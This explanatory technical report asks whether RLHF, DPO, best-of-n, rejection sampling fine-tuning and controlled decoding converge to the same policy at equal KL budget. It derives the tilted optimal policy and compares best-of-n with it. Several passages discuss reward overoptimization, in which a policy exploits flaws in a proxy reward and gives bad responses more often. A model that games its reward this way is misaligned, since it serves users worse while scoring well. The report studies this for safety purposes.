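# Do different alignment algorithms converge to the same policy at equal KL budget?

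## Five alignment methods and the KL budget

Alignment methods steer a language model towards responses that people judge to be better. The starting model has been trained on a large body of text and some worked demonstrations, so it can usually answer questions already. Alignment makes some of its responses more likely and others less likely. Five methods are in common use: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO), best-of-n sampling, rejection sampling fine-tuning and controlled decoding. Some change the model's weights, while others change only how a response is chosen. All of them trade off reward, the score that responses earn, against the aligned model's distance from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence. The question is whether two methods that move a model equally far by this measure produce the same model.

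The answer matters for safety because, if all five methods produce the same policy, swapping one for another changes the cost and convenience but not the risks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai analyzed seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the cheap ones that fit the standard training pipeline share almost all their failure modes. RLHF is the only one of the five methods above that they analyzed, so their work doesn't show whether the other four share its failure modes.

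### Policies and KL divergence

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses, called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before alignment. The aligned policy, π, is the distribution that results from applying an alignment method. This definition covers methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as best-of-n sampling, as well as methods that change them, such as RLHF.

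KL divergence compares the two distributions. For a prompt x and responses y,

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a response is under the aligned policy than under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over responses sampled from the aligned policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

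Take a prompt with only three possible responses:

| Response | π_ref | π | Density ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.20 × log 0.4 = −0.18 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 × log 1 = 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 × log 4 = 0.55 |

The contributions add up to 0.37 nats. Real responses are too numerous to list, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling responses from the aligned policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. For scale, an average log-ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000.

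KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the reference policy first, the same example gives 0.32 nats instead of 0.37. Nathan Lambert points out in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that this asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance. With the aligned policy first, the value is large when that policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

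A KL budget is the amount of KL divergence from the reference policy that a method may use, or turns out to have used. It limits how far a policy moves, but not in which direction. A policy that gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 also lies 0.37 nats from the reference policy above, but it favors A, while the other policy favors C. So equal budgets alone cannot explain why two methods end at the same policy, and the methods must also be optimizing the same reward.

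### Where the reward comes from

The reward usually comes from comparisons. Judges see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The judge picks a response that explains the scattering of short wavelengths over one that says it is basically just physics.

To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each response a hidden score r and relates the scores to choices:

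P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / ( exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂)) ) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have equal scores, judges are equally likely to pick either one. If one response scores 1 point higher, judges pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

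A reward model is a neural network that learns to output r. Developers commonly take a language model, attach a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. The Bradley-Terry model only approximates human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two common violations: preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different judges want different things.

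A proxy reward is the learned score that a method optimizes, and the gold reward is the standard of quality that the proxy stands in for. Ideally that standard is human judgment, but human judgments are expensive to collect in bulk, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, holding back a tenth for validation. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every stage. Both rewards rose at first, but with further optimization the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which is called overoptimization.

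### The five methods

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorts alignment methods by whether they change the model's weights. "Generator improvement" methods, such as RLHF, DPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning, update the weights. "Inference-time add-on" methods, such as best-of-n and controlled decoding, keep the model frozen and intervene when it generates a response.

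**RLHF** needs a reward model, a set of prompts and a copy of the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline: fine-tune a model on demonstrations, collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to them, then run reinforcement learning. In that last phase the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

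maximize over π: E( r(x,y) ) − β · KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) )

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of divergence, and a smaller β allows a larger one. In practice developers subtract β · ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ) from the reward of each sampled response. The training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current samples.

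Developers have set the KL of RLHF in several ways. In the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, a controller adjusted β during training to keep KL near a chosen target. It raised β by 2% at each update when the measured KL was far above the target and lowered it by 2% when the KL was far below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at the same budget and could be compared. Developers later moved to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. Without a penalty, the length of training sets the budget. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, and KL rose steadily during training. When they added one, it affected gold reward much as stopping early did. Most RLHF implementations still include a penalty to a reference policy as of 2026, but it is disappearing from the training of models that act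 as agents with tools. The recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have none, so for models like these the KL budget has to be measured after training.

**DPO** needs a fixed set of preference pairs, a reference policy and a value of β. It has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, whose best policy has a known formula, and used that formula to rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy itself:

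L_DPO = −E( log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )

This loss is the reward-model loss above with the score replaced by β times the log of the density ratio. Training pushes the winner's log-ratio above the loser's. If judges would split 73% to 27% on a pair, the scores differ by 1. To match that, the two log-ratios must differ by 1/β, which is 1 when β is 1 and 10 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore moves the policy much further from its reference.

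DPO is normally an offline method that learns from a fixed dataset of response pairs. Ideally the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, but developers often reuse public datasets instead. When the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a substitute reference policy to the winning responses. DPO also controls KL differently from RLHF. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that DPO trains toward the solution implied by the dataset and β together, whereas RLHF applies its penalty to every fresh sample. DPO spread quickly because it was simple. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Zephyr (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

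**Best-of-n** needs a reward model and enough computing power to generate n responses for every one the user sees. For each prompt, the system draws n independent responses from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one. The model itself does not change. In the three-response example, if the reward ranks C above B above A, then best-of-2 returns C with probability 0.19 instead of 0.10 and A with probability 0.25 instead of 0.50, at a KL of about 0.14 nats. The only setting is n. KL grows slowly with it, roughly as log n. Gao and colleagues reached about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and only about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Related techniques run in the "Pro" tiers of some chat products.

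**Rejection sampling fine-tuning** starts the same way and then trains on the results. The steps in Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* are to choose prompts, generate several responses to each from the current model, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune the model on the best ones with the ordinary loss for imitating demonstrations. "The best" can mean the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall, which affects what the model learns. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, picking the top five overall takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose responses all score low. The method changes the model's weights and has no KL term in its loss. Its KL depends on how many responses are generated for each one kept, how long the fine-tuning lasts, and how many rounds are run, since each round can start from the previous round's model.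 Lambert calls the method one of the most widely used and one of the least documented; the developers of the Llama 2 chat models used it. Some authors, including Gao and colleagues, also use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, where no training follows.

**Controlled decoding** steers a frozen model with a separately trained prefix scorer, which reads an unfinished response and predicts the average reward it would earn if the reference policy wrote the rest. Mudgal and colleagues use the scorer in two ways. The tokenwise version multiplies the reference probability of each candidate token by exp(λV), where V is the scorer's prediction for the response with that token added. It then rescales the results to sum to 1 and samples from them. The blockwise version draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from there until the response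 is complete. The guidance strength λ sets the KL of the tokenwise version. At λ = 0 the reference policy is unchanged, and a larger λ steers it more strongly. In the blockwise version, K and the block length M set the KL, because every block involves a new selection.

### What it would mean to converge

Each method has at least one setting that controls its strength. Researchers vary that setting and plot expected reward against KL to get a reward-KL curve for each method, and can then compare the methods at any budget. Mudgal and colleagues did this for several methods at budgets below 10 nats, because policies above that had shown clear signs of overfitting to the reward model.

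If two methods' curves coincide, the methods have converged in the sense that they earn equal reward at equal KL. This kind of convergence is the easiest to test, but two methods that fall equally short of the best attainable reward may still produce quite different responses.

In a stricter sense, the two aligned policies are the same if they are nearly equal as distributions, so that they give almost every response almost the same probability. Policies this close get nearly the same reward under any score of moderate range, including scores that nobody optimized.

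Convergence can also mean that the methods fail on the same prompts and through the same flaws in the proxy reward. This is the sense that matters for safety, and it is only loosely related to how close the policies' distributions are. Two very different policies can share a failure, for instance when both exploit a reward model that overrates long answers. Policies that are close on average can also differ in rare cases. If a harmful response has probability one in a million under one policy and one in ten thousand under another, that hundredfold difference can add less than 0.0005 nats to the KL divergence between them.

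Researchers have taken three positions on the question. The first is that the methods converge, since DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, and best-of-n almost samples from that objective's optimal policy, as Mudgal and colleagues note. The second is that the methods differ in practice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy, and that they optimize different objectives when that condition fails. The third is that equal KL is the wrong basis for comparison because, as Gao and colleagues argue, different algorithms can use very different amounts of KL for the same amount of optimization.

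## The case that all methods aim at one policy

The case for convergence is that maximizing expected reward within a KL budget has exactly one solution for a given reward and reference policy. Any policy within the budget that achieves almost as much expected reward must be almost the same as that solution. If all five methods get close to the maximum, they will therefore produce nearly the same policy.

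### The best policy at a given KL

Consider a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. RLHF maximizes

E_π(r) − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses sampled from π. Suppose that some policy already maximizes this. Moving a little probability from response y₁ to response y₂ raises the expected reward by r(y₂) − r(y₁) per unit moved. It also raises the penalty by β times the difference between the log density ratios of y₂ and y₁. At a maximum these two changes must cancel, because otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would help. So r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) has the same value for every response, and solving for π gives

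π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the tilted policy. A response that scores 1 point higher than another gains on it by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The formula is older than language models. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace it to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s, and credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing out in 2022 that it solves the RLHF problem.

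The balancing argument finds a candidate, but it doesn't prove that no other policy does as well. For that, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Then average both sides over the responses of any policy π, and write log(π*/π_ref) as log(π/π_ref) − log(π/π*). The result is

E_π(r) − β · KL(π || π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

The left side is the RLHF objective. On the right, log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π || π*) is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the tilted policy π* is the unique maximizer. Rafailov and colleagues gave essentially this proof when they introduced DPO. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) extends it to infinite sets of responses and shows that if every reward lies between −B and B, the density ratio of π* to the reference policy lies between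 exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). Tilting therefore can't add responses that the reference policy never gives or completely remove ones that it does.

RLHF sets the KL penalty coefficient β, which determines the policy's KL from the reference policy. As β falls from very large values towards zero, the tilted policy moves from the reference policy towards always giving the top-scoring response, and its KL keeps rising. Each KL budget therefore corresponds to one β, up to a ceiling at which the policy gives only the top-scoring response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability 0.1, the ceiling is 2.3 nats. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves in an appendix that the penalty and the budget lead to the same solutions.

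The three-response example from the previous section illustrates this. Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Suppose their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At the example's budget of 0.37 nats, the tilted policy has a β of about 0.83. The table compares it with the two policies from that example.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from π_ref | Expected reward | KL(π \|\| π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
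| Tilted policy π* | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.205 | 0 |
| Policy favoring C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.200 | 0.006 |
| Policy favoring A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.120 | 1.30 |

At the same KL budget, the policy favoring C gets almost the maximum reward and is almost identical to the tilted policy, while the policy favoring A gets far less and is far from the tilted policy.

A shared optimum can be bad, because tilting also magnifies errors in the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a stylized case in which a model rarely gives bad responses but the proxy reward mistakenly scores them above good ones. Suppose bad responses have a total probability of 0.001 and score 1 point higher than good ones. At a β of 0.1, the tilted policy gives bad responses 96% of the time, at a KL of 6.4 nats. Every method that reached this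 policy would give bad responses equally often.

### From a reward gap to a distance

The equation above holds for every policy, including π* itself. Subtracting the version for π from the version for π* gives

E_π*(r) − E_π(r) = β · KL(π || π*) + β · ( KL(π* || π_ref) − KL(π || π_ref) )

If the two policies have equal KL from the reference policy, the bracket is zero, and

KL(π || π*) = ( E_π*(r) − E_π(r) ) / β

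The distance from the best policy equals the reward gap divided by β. In the table, for example, the policy favoring C earns 0.0053 less than the tilted policy, so its distance from the tilted policy is 0.0053 / 0.83 = 0.006 nats.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) proves a slightly more general version. Its Lemma 2 shows that any policy that stays within the budget and earns within ε of the best reward has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the best policy (the paper writes α for 1/β). A policy is closer to the best policy than its reward gap alone would suggest if it uses less than the full budget, and further away, by exactly the excess, if it goes over.

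This result is strong because it does not depend on whether a method uses reinforcement learning, a classification loss or a filter on finished responses. It also means that a fact about one number, expected reward, implies a fact about the whole distribution.

KL divergences can't simply be added together to compare two methods, but Pinsker's inequality converts them into bounds that can. If the KL divergence between two policies is k nats, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(k/2). So if two methods each come within 0.02 nats of the tilted policy, the probability each assigns to any event is within 0.10 of the tilted policy's, and the two methods' probabilities differ by at most 0.20. Their average gold rewards can then differ by at most a fifth of the gold reward's range. These bounds are weak for rare events, such as the harmful response in the previous section's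 example.

How far a policy is from the best one, for a given shortfall in reward, depends on β. The β in these formulas belongs to the tilted policy at the KL in question, and it need not be the value a developer used in training. It is the slope of the best attainable curve of reward against KL. If that slope is 0.2 points of reward per nat, a method that falls 0.1 points short is 0.5 nats from the best policy, and by Pinsker's inequality the two policies can disagree on up to about half of the probability. If the slope is 0.02 points per nat, the same shortfall means 5 nats. At large budgets, where extra KL adds little reward, two methods can therefore have almost identical reward curves but very different policies.

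The identity also works in reverse, which makes the convergence view testable. The gap between a method's reward and the best attainable reward at the same KL, divided by β, is the method's distance from the optimum. Researchers can estimate the best attainable reward without training anything by sampling from the reference policy and weighting each response by exp(r/β). This needs more samples as the budget grows, because the responses with large weights become rare. Even without that estimate, comparing two methods at the same KL gives a lower bound. The best policy earns at least as much as the better method, so the worse method's distance from the optimum is at least the gap between the two methods divided by β. The gap has to be in the reward that the methods optimized, because a gap in gold reward does not convert to a distance in this way. The section on reward-KL curves covers measured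 reward gaps.

### How the methods come to share this optimum

RLHF aims at the tilted policy by construction, since its objective is the one that the tilted policy maximizes. DPO gets there by rewriting the reward. With the prompt back in the notation, the rearranged formula is

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it isn't needed. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, and β · log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

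P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

In the three-response example, the tilted policy's density ratios are 3.76 for C and 1.13 for B. Their logarithms differ by 1.2, and multiplying this difference by β = 0.83 recovers the reward difference of 1.

Replacing π* with a trainable policy and fitting it to the judges' choices gives the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every reward function equals β · log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, apart from a constant for each prompt, which affects neither the judges' choices nor the best policy. So minimizing the DPO loss over policies is the same as minimizing the ordinary reward-model loss over reward functions. Kang shows that the two losses are equal on any dataset of pairs, not just on average. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is therefore the tilted policy for the reward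 function that best fits the data, and RLHF reaches the same policy if both of its stages succeed.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover. They assume that optimization is exact, that the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, and that the policy class contains the solution.

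*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that DPO and RLHF with the same β share a policy even when the judges want different things. That policy can be a poor compromise. In one of the paper's constructions, a tiny minority strongly wants response b, and nearly everyone else mildly prefers a to b but wants other responses much more. The majority so consistently picks those other responses over both a and b that its mild preference for a over b hardly shows in the data. The reference policy almost never gives the other responses, and a budget of 1 nat is too small to make them likely. RLHF and DPO then both end up giving b, although a would be much better on average.

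Controlled decoding can reach the same policy one token at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) includes the formula for the ideal prefix scorer:

V(prefix) = β · log E_ref( exp(r/β) given the prefix )

where E_ref averages over the ways that the reference policy might finish the response. Suppose that the tokenwise decoder uses this scorer, with λ set to 1/β. The rescaling constant at each step is then exp(V/β) for the prefix so far, which cancels the factor from the step before. Over a complete response only the first and last factors survive, and the result is exactly π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. The scorer that Mudgal and colleagues trained predicts the plain average reward instead, which is one of the departures that a later section examines.

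Filtering finished responses can also produce the tilted policy. If developers kept each sampled response with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), the kept responses would follow the tilted policy exactly, and a model fine-tuned on enough of them would learn it. Rejection sampling fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring responses instead, so it tends to imitate best-of-n. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that best-of-n itself approaches the tilted policy as responses get longer, under strong simplifying assumptions. A softer version of best-of-n picks among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Wang and colleagues cite a result showing that its KL divergence from the tilted policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

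### What the argument assumes

The mathematics above is not in dispute. Dandapanthula and colleagues take the tilted policy as the outcome of post-training throughout their analysis, but they call this a simplifying assumption. Whether real methods converge depends on five premises:

- The methods optimize the same reward. Small differences matter, because the tilt magnifies them. If two learned rewards disagree by 0.5 about one response and agree about the rest, then at a β of 0.1 the odds of that response differ by a factor of about 150 between the two tilted policies. The section on why RLHF and DPO can end at different policies tests this premise.

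- They start from the same reference policy and cover the same prompts. Repeated rounds are harmless in the ideal case, since tilting twice with the same β equals tilting once with half of it. A substitute reference policy is not harmless, because it shifts the target. The identity also covers only the prompts that go into the average, and two methods may generalize differently to others. The sections on RLHF and DPO and on rejection sampling fine-tuning and controlled decoding take this up, and the former includes the condition on the reference policy that Yang and colleagues identified in 2026.

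- Their KL is equal on each prompt. Papers usually report an average over prompts. As the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes explicit, the RLHF objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, all with the same β. The identity therefore survives averaging, but only when the comparison is with a policy that has one β everywhere. Best-of-n doesn't divide its KL in that way, because it looks only at the ranking of responses. On a prompt where all responses score within 0.01 of each other, a tilted policy with a β of 0.1 moves by about 0.001 nats at most, while best-of-16 can still move by about 1.8 nats. The sections on best-of-n and on whether equal KL means equal optimization examine this.

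- The model can express the tilted policy. If it can't, RLHF with exact optimization finds the available policy with the smallest KL(π || π*), as Swamy and colleagues prove, but DPO may find a different one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that either method can come out ahead, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is the one that falls short. The section on RLHF and DPO covers these cases.

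- Training gets there. Real runs stop early, use finite data and often have no KL penalty at all. Kang limits the DPO equivalence to exact optimization and does not extend it to approximate implementations. Kang's results also suggest that the full policy is harder to learn than the best response. When every prompt has a clear best response, the expected loss from picking the wrong one falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, while existing guarantees for the whole policy improve only in proportion to that number. Two methods could therefore agree about which response is best long before they give all responses similar probabilities. The sections on equal optimization and on measured reward-KL curves show how close real training comes.

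## How close best-of-n comes to the optimal policy

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, whereas the tilted policy depends on the margins between their rewards. At equal KL, the two policies can still be identical, or they can be more than a nat apart, depending on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's responses.

### The best-of-n distribution

A response's quantile u is the probability that a new response to the same prompt, sampled from the reference policy, gets an equal or lower reward. The median response has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. If no two responses tie and each one is rare, the quantiles of responses sampled from the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

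Best-of-n returns a response at or below quantile u only if all n draws land there, which has probability uⁿ. The density of u under best-of-n is the derivative of this,

n · u^(n−1)

The density under the reference policy is 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the density ratio. Best-of-4 makes the very best responses 4 times as likely, makes a median response half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5), and almost never returns the worst. In general, best-of-n makes a response at most n times as likely.

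The KL divergence is therefore log n + (n−1) · E(log u), averaged over best-of-n's own responses. Integrating by parts gives E(log u) = −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

When responses repeat or tie, this formula overstates the true value, as a later section explains.

Now suppose that the reward equals u, so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 has a KL of 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 nats, and its average reward is n/(n+1) = 0.800. The tilted policy has a density proportional to exp(cu), where c = 1/β. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive its average reward and KL, which simplify to

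average reward = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c

KL = c · (average reward) − log( (e^c − 1)/c )

The tilted policy reaches a KL of 0.636 when c is about 4.92, and its average reward is then 0.804. Best-of-4's average reward is 0.0040 lower. By the identity in the previous section, its distance from the tilted policy is that gap divided by β, or about 0.02 nats.

| Quantile u | Density ratio, best-of-4 | Density ratio, tilted policy |
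|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| 0.90 | 2.92 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

The two policies' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.07, but the relative difference is much larger for the worst responses. Best-of-4 returns a response from the bottom tenth once in 10,000 times, while the tilted policy does so about once in 210. If the bottom tenth contained the harmful responses, best-of-4 would be much safer, even though the two policies are almost the same on average.

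### When the two policies are identical

The best-of-n density ratio can also be written as n · exp( (n−1) · log u ). This is an exponential tilt, so best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for any reward of the form b + β(n−1) · log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards no other form will do. In this report's notation, the two policies coincide if and only if

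P(reward ≤ r) = exp( (r − b) / (β(n−1)) ) for r ≤ b

The reward therefore has a ceiling b, and the shortfall below it follows an exponential distribution with average s = β(n−1), so responses are rarer the further they score below the ceiling. For every n, best-of-n equals the tilted policy with β = s/(n−1) and so lies on the optimal reward-KL curve.

Real responses are discrete, but that alone puts little distance between best-of-n and the optimal policy. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also analyze d equally likely responses with the same logarithmic reward. When n is at least 4, the distance is about n/(8(n−2)d²), which is 0.000025 nats for n = 4 and d = 100.

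Best-of-n and the tilted policy also coincide when the reward has only two levels, as when a checker marks answers to a math problem right or wrong. Suppose the reference policy is right 20% of the time. Best-of-4 is right whenever at least one draw is right, which happens 59% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, it preserves the relative probabilities among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The tilted policy does too, so the two are identical when their shares of right answers match, which happens at β = 0.57. Comparing them at equal KL requires the true KL, which is 0.36 nats here. Using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats, would pair best-of-4 with the wrong tilted policy.

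### Other distributions of reward

The same calculation works for other distributions. The table gives KL(best-of-n || tilted policy) in nats, with both policies at the same KL from the reference policy. That shared KL is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

| Distribution of reward under π_ref | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential shortfall below a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
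| Uniform | 0.02 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Normal | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Exponential upper tail | 0.31 | 0.70 | 1.45 |

Best-of-n and the tilted policy differ more when the reward has a longer upper tail. The tilted policy scales the probability of responses with exceptional scores in proportion to exp(r/β), while best-of-n can multiply their probability by at most n. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the known results showing the two policies are close assume bounded rewards and further regularity conditions.

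Two policies may differ much more than their reward curves suggest. In the normal case with n = 1,000, the average reward is 3.24 standard deviations above the reference average for best-of-n and 3.44 for the tilted policy at the same KL from the reference. The two would look close on a plot of reward against KL, but the KL divergence between them is 0.67 nats.

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and this cap matters most when the proxy reward is wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed response once in 1,000 times, and the proxy badly overrates it. Best-of-16 returns that response at most 1.6% of the time, however large the proxy's error. A tilted policy with the same KL budget of 1.84 nats can return it up to 36% of the time if the error is large enough to outweigh all other differences in reward.

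### Long responses

Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy for long responses, assuming that each response's m tokens are drawn independently from one distribution p and that its reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of sampled responses grows exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), which allows a KL budget of δ nats per token.

The proof depends on how often unusual responses occur. The chance that a random response has token frequencies v rather than the usual p is roughly exp( −m · KL(v || p) ). So among exp(mδ) draws, frequencies up to δ nats away from p appear, and more extreme ones almost never do. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of these draws. The tilted policy's frequencies score highest within δ nats of p, so best-of-n has nearly the same frequencies and reward per token. The link between reward gaps and distance then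 implies the theorem that KL(best-of-n || tilted policy), divided by m, tends to zero.

Best-of-n and the tilted policy differ at any given length. In one of the paper's examples, best-of-2 chooses between two-token responses written with a three-word vocabulary. The highest-scoring word fills each position 33.4% of the time, so it would fill both 11.2% of the time if the tokens were independent. It fills both only 7.8% of the time, so best-of-2 has made the tokens depend on each other, whereas the tilted policy keeps them independent.

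Dividing by length also makes large gaps look small, since 0.001 nats per token adds up to half a nat over 500 tokens. The required number of draws is also unrealistic for long responses. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 draws. In practice n stays fixed while responses vary in length, so the KL between best-of-n and the reference policy is at most log n. Dividing that KL by length also sends it to zero as responses get longer, so by this standard best-of-n would be equivalent to the reference policy. Without the division, the distance between best-of-n and the tilted policy need not vanish. If the reward is a sum of many independent token rewards, it is close to normal, and the distance for best-of-4 settles near the 0.11 nats in the table, however long the responses get.

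Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem in October 2026 to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The reward must still be a sum of local terms, each depending on two adjacent contexts, and n must still grow exponentially. The extension removes the least realistic assumption, independence, but doesn't bring the result much closer to practice. A language model with a limited context window is technically a Markov model, but its possible contexts vastly outnumber the tokens in any response, so real responses are far from the long-response limit. The theorem also assumes that the chain can return to every context, while a real response ends. And a reward model scores the correctness or helpfulness of a whole answer, which is rarely a sum of local scores.

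Yang and colleagues found small distances even without taking the limit of long responses. For randomly generated reference policies and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the distance stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The rewards were logarithms of random probabilities, which tend to have a long lower tail and a short upper one. This shape is close to the exponential shortfall for which the policies coincide, so the test favored small distances.

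### Win rate instead of expected reward

Gui and colleagues change the objective so that the distribution of reward doesn't matter. They look for the policy with the highest win rate against the reference policy at each KL. A response at quantile u beats a random reference response with probability u, so a policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses. The best policy therefore tilts by u instead of by the reward, which is the uniform case worked out above. Best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time, and the optimal policy's win rate at the same KL is never more than 1 percentage point higher. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal" for win rate.

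Some ways of filtering responses do worse than best-of-n at the same KL. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses pass, rewind-and-repeat has a KL of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At 0.636 nats, it wins 73.5% of the time, against 80.0% for best-of-4, and is about 0.34 nats from the win-rate optimum.

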